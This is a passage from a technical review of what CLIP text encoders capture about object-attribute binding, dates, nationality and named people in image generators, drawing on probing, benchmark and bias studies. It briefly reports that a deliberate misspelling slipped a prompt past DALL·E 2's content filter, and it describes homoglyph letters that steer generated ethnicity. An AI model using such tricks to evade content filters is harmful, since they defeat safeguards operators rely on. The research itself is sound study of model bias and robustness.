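where the $c$ terms stand for the colour and the shape alone and $r$ is whatever remains. If every remainder were zero, the right caption and the swapped one would have the same sum, and CLIP would be a true bag of words. As it is, the two captions differ by

$$\left(r_{\text{red cube}} + r_{\text{blue sphere}}\right) - \left(r_{\text{blue cube}} + r_{\text{red sphere}}\right).$$

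Separate attributes and object types account for about 84% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors, and whole objects account for about 92%, so each leaves a small but real remainder. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the $c$ terms, the probes' accuracy on separate attributes fell from 100% to 6%, but the probes still identified whole objects 99% of the time.

Unlike the similarity score, which weights everything in the vector equally, a trained probe can ignore the large part that both captions share and use the small part that differs. The parts that differ also seem to point in different directions for text and for images. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of their text probes with those of their image probes and found a cosine similarity of only 0.20 for the coloured shapes, which rose to 0.75 with the matrix.

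The remainders don't seem to follow a simple rule, either. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of attributes, then tested them on objects left out of training. Once training covered more than 30% of the possible objects, the predicted vectors contained the right attributes with over 80% accuracy, but they were much worse at preserving which attributes belonged together. It is as if CLIP stored a separate entry for each pairing, so that knowing the entries for a red cube and a brown sphere wouldn't let you work out the entry for a brown cube.

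Koishigarina and colleagues found the same limit. The matrix got 94.3% of the test cases right when the training data included scenes with certain pairings, such as a brown cube, but only 1.29% when they left out every such scene.

This probably explains much of the disagreement with Kamath and colleagues. Their decoder had to produce a complete sentence from an open vocabulary, often about animals that seldom appear together in web captions. To get "an orange rhino" right, it would have needed the remainder for a pairing that may never have appeared in its training data. The probes only had to choose among a few colours, after training on captions that had the same wording and included every individual pairing, so they could succeed where the decoder failed.

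An image generator falls somewhere in between. It is trained on far more captions than that decoder was, so its training data probably includes most ordinary pairings, but the captions are in natural language and don't label each object separately. The probes show what a generator could learn to recover from CLIP, which may be much more than it actually recovers.

### What ordinary captions fail to teach

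Yuksekgonul and colleagues attributed CLIP's poor binding to the lack of matching examples with swapped attributes in its training batches. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *CLIP Won’t Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, argue that the more fundamental cause is how people photograph and describe things. They annotated 100 pictures from a large web collection. About 95% showed more than one object, but captions mentioned only around 60% of the objects and gave an average of 0.57 attributes per object. In about 90% of the pictures some object stood out, and people tend to describe such objects and omit the rest.

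To see how this affects training, they built an artificial dataset of handwritten digits with six attributes, including colour, size and rotation. Each picture holds one or two digits and has a caption such as "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". They trained small CLIP models on captions with either realistic or better statistics, then tested them on swapped captions. In the best setting, every picture had two digits, every caption described both with an average of 3.5 attributes each, and neither digit stood out.

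| Training data (binding accuracy, %) | Colour | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 50 | 54 | 51 |
| Realistic, larger model and batch | 55 | 66 | 74 |
| Realistic, with swapped captions added | 77 | 76 | 75 |
| Best setting | 95 | 91 | 92 |
| Best setting, larger model and batch | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Guessing gives 50%, and the figures include only pictures in which the model recognised the attribute of both digits, so they exclude failures to recognise a colour. Swapped captions helped, as they had for NegCLIP, but better data helped more. Two of the other three attributes were harder, and accuracy on them stayed below 70% in the best setting until the model and batch size grew.

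If a caption describes only the object in the middle, a model can find the picture from that object's attributes without pairing attributes with objects. It has nothing to pair if the caption gives no attributes. Accuracy also declined when captions gave more than about 3.5 attributes per digit, probably because a long enough list identifies the picture regardless of which digit each attribute belongs to.

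The experiment uses a small world with a vocabulary of 33 tokens, and 100 annotated pictures give only a rough idea of what web data look like. The measure is also a matching test, so it can't show whether the text encoders in these models failed to encode the pairing or encoded it differently from the image encoders. The experiment does establish that CLIP's design and loss allow it to learn binding when the data require it.

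Uselis and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, with swapped objects among the wrong answers, and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half of them to bind the rest reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to almost perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. These encoders had learned a rule for combining attributes that carries over to new pairings, which CLIP apparently hasn't learned.

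### Relations, and the vectors at the words

CLIP seems to handle small relational words like "from" and "in" worse than colours. In "a soldier from Japan in Germany", these words decide which country bears on who the soldier is. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one word in captions of up to five sentences, either a colour or a spatial relation such as "on". They then tested whether a linear probe trained on unedited captions would predict the new word. The probe on CLIP's pooled vector predicted the new colour about 40% of the time, close to the 42% for a probe on plain word counts. For relations, it was correct about 13% of the time, compared with 43% for word counts.

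For spatial relations in long captions, even the presence of a word is harder to read from CLIP's pooled vector than from a bag of words. The gap was smaller for single-sentence captions, where the probe on CLIP's vector scored about half as far above chance as word counts did for relations, and nearly as far for colours.

In another test, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in each caption ("cat on mat" became "mat on cat") and trained a probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. The probe was right only 57.4% of the time, compared with exactly 50% for word counts alone. They treat this as an upper limit on how much CLIP retains about which object is where, because the original order is usually more plausible and the probe may have used that cue. But the test could also understate what CLIP retains. The meaning of an unfamiliar sentence doesn't show whether it is the original,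 so the probe might do poorly even if the encoder preserved word order perfectly. The colour probes of Koishigarina and colleagues are a better test of binding because they had a well-defined answer to find, though they test an easier kind of binding.

The results so far concern the pooled embedding, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the token states, the vectors at individual words, which preserve the words themselves much better. When Garg and Shani probed the vector at the relation word instead of the pooled one, they could identify the relation almost every time. This is unsurprising, since the word enters the encoder at that position, but it means a word can be almost absent from the pooled embedding and still reach the generator.

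It is less certain whether those vectors also show which adjective belongs to which noun. According to *TIE* (2026), standard similarity scores between the final vectors of an adjective and a noun overlap heavily for pairs that belong together and pairs that don't. Attention in the encoder's first layer, which determines how much each word draws on the others, distinguishes the pairs more clearly, so the pairing affects the computation early on. The similarity scores between single words may miss information that a probe could read, as the scores for whole captions did.

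## Whether the encoder and the image register an era

Premise 2 of the claim about CLIP is that the text encoder fails to represent cues such as an era. Dates are the easiest of these cues to check, because errors can be counted in years. Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025), in *A Matter of Time*, measured how well CLIP and similar models date objects. They collected 10,091 pictures of cars, phones, ships, musical instruments, aircraft and weapons from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, each with the year the object first appeared, from 1715 to 2024.

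### Dating a picture by similarity

The method involves no training. The text encoder turns a sentence such as "Was built in the year 1943" into a pooled embedding $T_y$, once for each of the 325 years from 1700 to 2024, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector $I$. The prediction is the year whose sentence is most similar to the picture:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; I \cdot T_y.$$

With CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, the prediction was off by 6.99 years on average. The average error was 8.18 years for an OpenCLIP model with the same design as SDXL's second encoder, and 6.20 years for the best of the 37 models.

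CLIP did badly on colours in the same kind of matching test, but the fault could have been in either encoder or in the comparison of their outputs. A success is easier to interpret because it requires all three to work. If the text encoder gave 1943 and 2020 interchangeable vectors, the image encoder could not make up for it.

The averages are flattering, though, since cars and phones make up 87% of the pictures. The results for one of the best models, from the EVA-CLIP family, vary a lot by object:

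| Object | Pictures | Mean error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4,393 | 2.6 |
| Mobile phones | 4,337 | 2.7 |
| Aircraft | 69 | 14.3 |
| Ships | 841 | 18.1 |
| Musical instruments | 436 | 32.9 |
| Weapons | 15 | 33.5 |

The phones all date from 1984 or later, so a model that always predicted 2004 would never be off by more than 20 years. The instruments go back to 1715, and some kinds have changed little in appearance since then, so an error of 33 years may reflect the difficulty of dating instruments more than a poor encoder. Fifteen weapons are too few to support any conclusion.

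Some models failed. The ViT-B/32 design had an error of 9.5 years when trained on OpenAI's data and 144.5 years when trained on CommonPool, another web collection. The larger error is roughly what one would get by dating everything to the middle of the nineteenth century. Size can matter too. Of two models from the ViTamin family trained on the same data, the small one was off by 75.8 years and the large one by 6.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work on dating art that pretrained models pick up signals of period, but that these signals depend on the task and the dataset. So a CLIP-style encoder isn't guaranteed to register dates, although the ones in Stable Diffusion and SDXL appear to.

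The wording around the year also affects the error. For CLIP, the error was 8.8 years with "Was built in the year", 19.3 years with "Was invented in the year", and 48.3 years with the number alone.

This last figure makes the bare year look worse than it is. Tekaya and colleagues also scored each prediction from 0 to 1. For the newest objects, a prediction got full marks if it was within 5 years and nothing if it missed by more than 15. For the oldest, those limits were 20 and 50 years. The bare year still averaged 0.70, against 0.86 for "Was built in the year". So at most 30% of the pictures can have scored zero, and those must have missed by something like a century or more to raise the mean error to 48 years. A plausible reason for such large misses is that a bare four-digit number in a web caption is often a price or a model number. In "a soldier in 1943", the word "in" should help to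 mark the number as a date, but Tekaya and colleagues didn't test that phrasing.

### The order of the years

The year embeddings alone give more direct evidence about the text encoder than the images do. Tekaya and colleagues reduced each of the 325 embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/32 to a single number with kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main direction, possibly a curved one, along which a set of vectors varies. The method had no information about the order of the years, but sorting by that number put them in nearly chronological order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs, was 0.84, meaning that about 92% of all pairs of years were in the right order.

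Spelling may account for some of this. The years 1943 and 1944 share three of their four tokens, so even an untrained encoder would probably give them similar vectors. A control encoder, like the one in the colour probes, would have helped to show how much spelling contributes. But shared digits can't explain why the 1950s come after the 1940s, because nothing in the spelling marks 5 as later than 4. They also can't explain why the embedding of a year resembles pictures of things from that year.

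The researchers then fitted a smooth curve through the year embeddings, placed each picture at the nearest point on the curve and read off the year. The error was 9.00 years after they reduced the vectors to 13 dimensions, about the same as the 9.10 years with all 512. *TimeLineXR* (Tekaya, Passecker and Zeppelzauer, 2026) turned the curve into a 3D display and reported that the error rose to 15.30 years with only three dimensions. Most of this encoder's information about the year thus seems to fit into about 13 dimensions.

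Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't use the pooled embedding, but the token states it reads include the end-marker vector from which CLIP computes that embedding. Any information the embedding contains about the year therefore reaches the generator too.

For eras, then, premise 2 is false of this encoder, at least as to whether the information is present. How precise that information is remains less certain. An average error of seven years is easily small enough to separate a soldier in 1943 from one in 2020, but it might blur 1943 and 1950, by which time Germany had a quite different army or none. The text encoder could be more precise than the test suggests, since the error also includes the image encoder's mistakes.

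### Dates in pictures of people

Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer tested only objects, and they name clothing and other human-centred subjects as a gap. Barancová, Wevers and van Noord (2023) had already filled part of this gap in *Blind Dates*, where they used OpenCLIP to date press photographs taken between 1950 and 1999. Their collection had 39,866 photographs, more than three quarters of which show people.

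Matching each photograph to "a photograph from the year" followed by a number gave an average error of 15.8 years. This is poor, since always answering 1975 would give an average error of only about 12.5 years if the photographs were spread evenly over the fifty years. A simple classifier trained on the same image embeddings reduced the error to 6.65 years. As with the colours, the embeddings contained information that the comparison with text did not reveal. The presence of a person also lowered the expected error, from about 7.2 years to 5.5, probably because clothes and hairstyles date a picture. These results show that pictures of people contain cues from which CLIP can learn dates, but they concern its image side, so they don't show that the text encoder links 1943 to a particular style of uniform.

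In the matching test, OpenCLIP tended to date the photographs too early. Nearly all of them were black and white, and when Barancová and colleagues colourised them by machine, the error fell to 13.2 years and the bias shifted towards the present. OpenCLIP had apparently learned to treat the absence of colour as a sign of age.

In *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, Offert (2023) had made a broader version of this point, arguing that for CLIP and the generators that depend on it, "the recent past is literally black and white". Offert's evidence is a close reading of a few pictures. Asked for a colour photograph of a fascist parade in 1935, with a misspelling to get past the content filter, DALL·E 2 imitated the look of early Kodachrome slides. Removing such period looks took many extra keywords in both DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. A handful of prompts can't establish how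 general this is, but if the argument is right, a date will change a picture's medium (its film stock, or whether it is a photograph at all) more reliably than its content.

### What a period changes in the picture

A benchmark of 30,000 generated pictures can test whether images register an era. It combines 100 prompts about everyday activities, such as "a person ironing clothes", with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and five decades from the 1910s to the 1990s. SDXL, SD3 and FLUX.1 each produced ten pictures per prompt. For any one activity, the prompts differ only in the period, so a consistent difference between the pictures must come from the date. The prompts name no historical events, so the benchmark tests general associations with a period rather than factual accuracy.

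The style of the pictures closely followed the period. An automatic classifier labelled 947 of SDXL's 1,000 pictures for the 17th century as engravings, and 909 of its pictures for the 18th. SD3 and FLUX.1 mostly produced paintings for those centuries and photographs for the 20th and 21st. Decades, which CLIP has to assemble from digits, also had clear effects. About 70% of SDXL's pictures for the 1930s were monochrome. FLUX.1's pictures for the 1950s were 47% monochrome and 46% colour photography, which is similar to the mix in real photography from that decade.

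The association was strong enough to persist despite contrary instructions. When the researchers asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and added a negative prompt against black and white, it still produced mainly engravings for the 17th to 19th centuries. For the decades, it produced fewer monochrome images, but paintings and illustrations replaced them more often than colour photographs did.

Objects matched the era less reliably. The researchers had GPT-4o list things that might wrongly appear in each scene, about nine per prompt, and then used a vote among three vision-language models to decide whether each was present. This method flagged anachronisms in about 20% of SD3's pictures for the 19th century and 25% for the 1930s. The rate was 12–13% in every century for FLUX.1 and stayed below 5% for SDXL.

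These rates are rough, because the vote agreed with the majority of human judges on 75% of the 1,800 SD3 pictures checked. If most judges saw an anachronism in a quarter of those pictures, a detector that never flagged anything would also agree with them 75% of the time.

For ironing in the 17th century, all ten of SD3's pictures contained modern equipment according to the vote, as did seven of FLUX.1's and two of SDXL's. Pictures for music prompts sometimes included modern audio devices. The activity word seems to introduce its usual modern objects, and the period then restyles the scene around them.

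SDXL, the only one of the three without a T5 encoder, had the fewest anachronisms by a wide margin. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CLIP loses the date. But SDXL's low rate may be a side effect of its style. Its pictures of early periods are mostly engravings, and a model that imitates old engravings will tend to copy their contents as well, or to draw objects too sketchily for anyone to call them modern.

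### Who appears

The same pictures show whether a date affects who is in them. The face classifier FairFace assigned each face a gender and a racial category, and the researchers compared the share of faces in each category with GPT-4o's estimates of who would plausibly have done each activity in each period.

The date clearly had some effect. SDXL showed 930 men and 70 women for the 17th century, while SD3 showed 300 men and 700 women for the 1950s. In all three generators, the people were overwhelmingly White in early periods and became more diverse only in the most recent periods. If an encoder had dropped the period, its generator would have shown the same mix throughout.

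But the activity often had more influence than the date. FLUX.1 showed too many men cooking, even in centuries when GPT-4o estimated that most cooks were women. It showed mostly women in education scenes from the 17th and 18th centuries, for which GPT-4o estimated a male majority. Averaged over the periods, FLUX.1 overrepresented men in cooking scenes by about 14 percentage points and women in education scenes by about 32.

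"Too many" here means more than the language model GPT-4o guessed. The researchers checked GPT-4o's guesses against historical statistics on education, agriculture and work, and they were off by 4.6 points on average. But those statistics start in the 19th century, give continents instead of racial categories and don't cover cooking, so the estimate for an 18th-century kitchen is unchecked.

The estimates also cover the whole world, because the prompts name no country. This contributes to the largest deviations, such as the overrepresentation of White people in cooking scenes by nearly 59 points. Someone who took "the 18th century" in an English prompt to mean Europe would expect far more White faces than the global estimates give, but images that fit this reading are scored as errors.

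The face classifier is another source of doubt. A second classifier agreed with it on gender for 96% of a sample and on race for 91%, but both were trained on photographs and could make the same mistakes on a 17th-century engraving. These doubts limit confidence that a particular mix is wrong, but they do not undermine the finding that the mix changes with the period, because that finding requires no historical baseline.

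### The encoder, the image network or the captions

The date in a prompt reaches the image network, and it controls the style of the picture more reliably than who appears in it. Of the three places where this difference could arise, the text encoder is the least likely, because the words "17th century" that lead SDXL to draw an engraving should also affect who is shown cooking. Once the date has reached the image network, the network can in principle use it for both.

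If CLIP were the bottleneck, generators with stronger encoders should handle dates much better, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026), human judges assessed whether five generators correctly rendered cues such as a season, an animal's age, the date of a map or the period of an artwork. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has only CLIP, did best with 46% correct. FLUX.1, which adds T5, came second with 38%, although its pictures were much cleaner. These results give no sign that adding T5 solves the problem, but with roughly 100 pictures per model, the eight-point gap could be chance. The test also deliberately excluded depictions of people, to avoid mixing questions of time with questions of stereotype.

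Holtermann and colleagues suspect that CLIP is not very sensitive to expressions of time. They computed CLIP's similarity score between each prompt and its picture and found no correlation with the human judgments about time (−0.03). But the score also had no correlation with whether the picture showed the right subject (0.02), which CLIP is normally good at recognising, so the score was probably too crude for either purpose.

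Two versions of FLUX.1, Dev and Schnell, allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same text encoders. On the time questions in the WISE benchmark, many of which require working out what a date implies, they score 0.58 and 0.44 out of 1, according to figures collected in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026). The encoders can't explain that gap. When Niu and colleagues rewrote the prompts to spell out the answer, Dev's score rose to 0.70, so part of its difficulty was with inference. Qwen-Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which have stronger language models, score somewhat higher on the original prompts, at 0.63 and 0.71. Better encoders may well help with inference, but these systems also differ from FLUX.1 in many other ways.

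That leaves the image network and the captions it learned from, and the captions could explain a good deal. No photographs of the 17th century exist, so a picture captioned with that century is usually an engraving, a painting or a photograph of an old object. The century therefore predicts style better than most things in a caption can. The people in those pictures are the ones artists chose to depict, who are a poor sample of the population. Pictures captioned "ironing", by contrast, are mostly modern. A network that learned these patterns perfectly would also reproduce the pictures' omissions. This explanation is an inference. The benchmark paper also suggests that correlations in the training data may be responsible, but it doesn't count who appears in training pictures from each period.

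The image network may also introduce errors. A prompt for ironing in the 17th century combines two cues that rarely occur together in captions, and the network seems to handle them separately, drawing an iron for the activity and using brushwork to suggest the period. One could test whether the encoder or the image network is responsible by freezing the encoder and training only the image network on pictures in which the period and the activity together determine who appears. If the generator then showed the right people for new combinations of period and activity, the encoder must already have been supplying enough information.

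## Whether the encoder registers a nationality or a named person

Premise 2 of the claim about CLIP also covers nationalities and named people. Errors about these can't be measured in years, as errors about dates can, so researchers have mostly checked whether the picture changes when the cue does, or whether CLIP can match a name to a face. Some of the clearest evidence on nationality comes from prompts that don't mention a country.

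### A single foreign letter

The Latin "o" and the Greek omicron look the same on most screens, but computers store them as different characters, so CLIP receives different tokens for them. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced one letter of a prompt with a look-alike from another script, usually in an unimportant word. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek capital alpha, DALL·E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four resembled Athens. When they replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean letter, the images showed women of Asian appearance. The effect also appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5, though sometimes less clearly.

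To measure the effect, they wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about things like food, clothing and religion. Here they didn't swap a letter but inserted the foreign one where an adjective would go, just before "actress" for example. They generated each picture with and without the letter from the same initial noise. Their main measure is

$$\text{Relative Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde{x}_i, z_i) - S(x_i, z_i)}{S(x_i, z_i)},$$

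where $x_i$ is the picture without the letter, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the one with it, and $z_i$ is a prompt that spells out the culture, such as "A photo of a Korean actress". $S$ is the cosine similarity between picture and prompt according to a separate OpenCLIP model. A Relative Bias of 50% means that the letter made the pictures half as similar again to the spelled-out prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Greek letter mainly affected buildings, the Korean and African letters had a strong effect on people, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall.

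Similarity scores are hard to interpret, and they missed a good deal in the tests of colours. In the journal version of the paper, Struppek and colleagues added a plainer measure. They asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether, for example, the people looked Korean or a building was in Greek style. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including a version whose text encoder they had retrained to ignore the foreign letters.

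| Letter | People: no letter | People: with letter | People: retrained encoder | Buildings: no letter | Buildings: with letter | Buildings: retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 54.5 | 8.3 |
| Cyrillic | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Arabic | 4.7 | 45.4 | 6.3 | 0 | 39.1 | 0.3 |
| Korean | 0.8 | 67.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |
| African | 12.3 | 99.1 | 13.9 | 0.9 | 34.8 | 1.2 |

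The African letter is an "o" with a dot below it. A human reader wouldn't take it as a request for anything, but it raised the share of people with an "African appearance" from 12% to 99%. An encoder this sensitive to a stray letter is unlikely to miss the word "Nigerian". The low figures are harder to interpret. The Greek letter seemed to barely change the people, but BLIP-2 may be unable to distinguish a Greek face from an Italian one. The effect also tends to weaken in longer prompts.

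### Where the association is stored

Struppek and colleagues retrained a copy of CLIP's text encoder for 500 steps. The copy learned to give a prompt containing a foreign letter the same vector that the original encoder gives the all-Latin version, and to keep the vectors of other prompts unchanged. They did not change the U-Net, and the effect almost disappeared.

This doesn't show where the association was stored. Identical vectors would remove the effect even if the U-Net had stored the link between the letter and Korea.

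A test on the text vectors alone is more informative. It asks whether Korean letters are closer to words like "Seoul" than to words like "Berlin". For a word $w$, let $s(w)$ be its average similarity to a set of Latin letters minus its average similarity to a set of foreign ones. With $X$ a list of seven Western words and $Y$ a list of seven words for the other culture, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w\in X} s(w) - \operatorname{mean}_{w\in Y} s(w)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y} s(w)}.$$

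With lists of equal length, $d$ can't exceed 2. For the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, $d$ was 1.81 for Greek, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for the African letters, and all five results were statistically significant. The test uses no images or U-Net, so this association must be in the text encoder.

A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on a hundred languages, showed no significant association for any of the five scripts. This fits CLIP's training objective, which is to match captions with pictures. If most captions are in English, a Korean letter is a good hint that the picture comes from Korea, which makes the match easier. The letter is presumably little help if the training data includes Korean captions for all kinds of pictures.

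Struppek and colleagues also skipped the prompt and changed the vectors directly. They subtracted the embedding of the Latin "o" from that of a foreign letter and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt:

$$E(\text{“A man sitting at a table”}) + \big[E(\text{Korean letter}) - E(\text{“o”})\big].$$

The pictures took on Korean features, and the Arabic letter worked the same way. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, with no score. If this holds generally, a nationality shifts the vectors in roughly the same way across many prompts. A linear rule can easily detect such a shift without attribute binding.

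The same property could make assignment harder. A letter inside "of" changed how the actress looked, even though it has nothing to do with her. CLIP's mask allows this because every word after the letter can draw on it. The test prompts didn't mention two people of different nationalities, so the experiments show only that CLIP registers the cue.

### Country names in prompts

People who want a Japanese house will normally write "Japan" instead of inserting a Japanese character. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) studied this more ordinary kind of prompt in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*. They had DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion generate images of ten common nouns, including house, kitchen, dress and wedding, with and without a country name. Then 540 people in 27 countries rated, from 1 to 5, how well the images reflected their surroundings.

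| Average rating | No country | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 2.34 | 3.78 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Averaged over the two models, the rating rose in all 27 countries. For Stable Diffusion, it rose from 1.94 to 3.13 in Japan but only from 3.46 to 3.51 in the United States, presumably because the default pictures already looked American. The longer prompts also contained the word "typical", which may have helped. But that word was the same for every country, so it can't explain why Japanese raters found the results more Japanese and Latvian raters found them more Latvian. The encoder must have registered the country name.

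Even with the country named, many ratings were mediocre, averaging between 3 and 3.5 for 14 of the 27 countries. CLIP doesn't obviously explain this. DALL·E 2 also relies on CLIP embeddings, yet naming the country improved its ratings almost twice as much as Stable Diffusion's, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

The sample probably makes both models look better than they are. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried to recruit in 88 countries but got enough answers from only 27, most of them in Europe, with South Africa as the only African country. Their raters also judged objects and places, not the people in the pictures. They tried replacing the raters with CLIP's similarity score between a picture and a prompt naming the country, but found it inadequate. Relative Bias relies on the same kind of score, so the BLIP-2 answers probably deserve more weight.

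### A stereotype also shows that the cue got through

An encoder can register a nationality without representing it accurately. *SCoFT*, which proposes a way to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, criticises the original model for treating dirty buildings as representative of some nations. Pictures of these buildings are bad evidence that the encoder drops the country name, because the buildings would then look the same for every country.

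A model registers a nationality if adding it to the prompt makes any difference to $p(a \mid y)$, the distribution of the gender or ethnicity shown. It represents the nationality accurately only if the new distribution resembles the actual population. The African letter easily meets the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second. Struppek and colleagues repeated their Relative Bias measurement with the adjectives for Africa's ten most populous countries in place of "African". The pictures matched most of these about as well as they had matched "African", but matched "Egyptian", "Algerian" and "South African" much less well. The researchers suspect that the OpenCLIP model used for scoring handles some of these words badly. Another possibility is that the letter evokes a single stereotype of an African person, which leaves out much of the continent.

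The distinction matters for any method that adds diversity. A stereotyped signal is enough for a method to detect that a prompt specifies a nationality and leave the image unchanged, but doing so also preserves the stereotype. "A Brazilian doctor" rules out very few appearances, because Brazilians have ancestors from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. If a generator has learned to depict only one kind of Brazilian, its images for this prompt need more diversity, even though the prompt specifies a nationality.

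The country ratings can't show whether such a stereotype comes from the encoder or the image network. Both were trained on captioned images from the internet, so both could have learned it.

### Matching a name to a face

CLIP's text encoder can produce a vector that reflects what a particular Korean actor looks like only if its training data included captioned pictures of that actor; having learned the word "Korean" helps little. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) uses this dependence on training pictures to test whether someone's photographs were in a model's training data.

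To test whether CLIP recognises a person, Hintersdorf and colleagues used up to 30 photographs of the person and 1,000 candidate names, including the right one. They put each name into a template such as "a photo of [name]". For each photograph, CLIP's prediction was the name whose text vector was most similar to the photograph's vector, the same method used to date cars and phones. The most frequent prediction across the photographs was the result for that template. They did this with 21 templates and counted the person as recognised if at least one gave the right name.

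One success in 21 is a stricter test than it sounds, because a random guess for a single photograph is right only one time in a thousand, and a name has to rank first across many photographs. As with dates, success also requires both encoders to work.

They first tested three OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million captioned pictures. To make the task hard, they chose 144 actors who each appeared fewer than 300 times in the data. Each model recognised more than 69% of them on average, and larger models did better. The models recognised none of the eight actors who were missing from the data, though eight people is a very small control group.

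In a second, better-controlled experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues added named pictures of 100 actors to a collection of 2.8 million pictures whose captions contained no names, and left out 100 other actors. They then trained new CLIP models on this collection. With 75 pictures per person, the models recognised over 95% of the included actors and fewer than 2% of those left out.

The second figure shows that the hints in a name were not enough for the models to identify the actors. A name usually suggests a gender and often an origin, which would narrow down the thousand candidates considerably, but if that were enough, the models would also have named many of the actors they had never seen.

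The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures. It was about two in three with ten pictures per person, and 24.9% for one of the models with a single picture. In the larger collection, the biggest model recognised about three in five of the actors with 25 to 50 pictures, even though they were about 30 to 60 times rarer, relative to the size of the collection, than people with ten pictures in the smaller one. So the number of pictures seems to matter more than their share of the data, but the two models also differed in size.

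### What the vector of a name contains

CLIP does even better with real celebrities. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, September 2026) compared single photographs of celebrities with the text vectors of 500 names. OpenAI's CLIP chose the right name 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. MetaCLIP, which uses the same method with different training data, scored 70.1%, and SigLIP scored 47.0%.

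SigLIP scored low here, although SigLIP models had done better than CLIP models at matching colours to objects. The comparison involves only one model of each kind, and their training data also differ. Still, if weak binding were what kept an encoder from representing a named person, one would expect SigLIP to score higher than CLIP.

The 88.7% was a reference point for the study's main experiment, which used embeddings from face-recognition systems. These systems are trained to tell faces apart, without any text. Rubab and colleagues used photographs of one group of people to fit a linear map from these embeddings to CLIP's image vectors, then applied it to people outside that group. When they matched the converted embeddings to CLIP's text vectors, they got the right name for up to 63.0% of the embeddings.

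This result is more informative about the text encoder than the higher figure. It suggests that the vector of a famous name reflects, fairly systematically, what the person looks like. If CLIP had instead learned an arbitrary code for each celebrity, shared by its two encoders but unrelated to the person's looks, a linear map fitted on other people could not have reproduced those codes, yet the map worked most of the time. A generator needs less information about a person's looks than this to get their gender and ethnicity right.

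Fame makes a large difference. Rubab and colleagues sorted the people in another collection, LFW, by how many photographs it has of each:

| Photographs of the person | CLIP's own image vectors (% correct) | Converted face-recognition embeddings (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| 2–3 | 28.7 | 22.1 |
| 4–10 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| 11–50 | 51.3 | 34.4 |
| 51 or more | 87.1 | 95.2 |

These counts are only a stand-in for how often each person appears in CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not published. But the trend agrees with the experiment in which Hintersdorf and colleagues controlled the number of pictures of each person.

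### How the encoder assembles the subject of a prompt

A name is usually several tokens, and CLIP has to combine them. Causal tracing by Basu and colleagues (a different group from Basu, Babu and Pruthi) pointed to the first self-attention layer at the last token of the key phrase, which in "Van Gogh" is part of "Gogh". That layer is also the first place where "Gogh" can receive information from "Van", so CLIP may combine the parts of a name there.

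A less interesting possibility is that repairing the vectors this early just removes the noise added by the tracing before the other eleven layers process the prompt. The test would then show where one can repair the damage, not where the knowledge is.

Basu and colleagues backed up the tracing by editing the encoder. They replaced one matrix $W_0$ in a self-attention layer with the matrix $W$ that minimises

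$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2 .$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector that the matrix receives at the last token of a phrase, and $v_i$ is the output it should now give, taken from the replacement phrase. The second term keeps the change small so that other prompts still work. The edit succeeded in the first layer and failed in the others, which is better evidence that the first layer is special. The edit takes less than a second and can remove ten styles or objects at once.

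They used the same method to update "President of the US". The pictures' similarity to a caption naming Donald Trump as president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to one naming Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. This agrees with the larger set of edits by Arad and colleagues. But the tracing covered objects, artistic styles, colours and actions, and included artists' names only as styles, so it doesn't directly show how CLIP handles a prompt for a portrait of a named person.

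### Famous names, obscure names and roles

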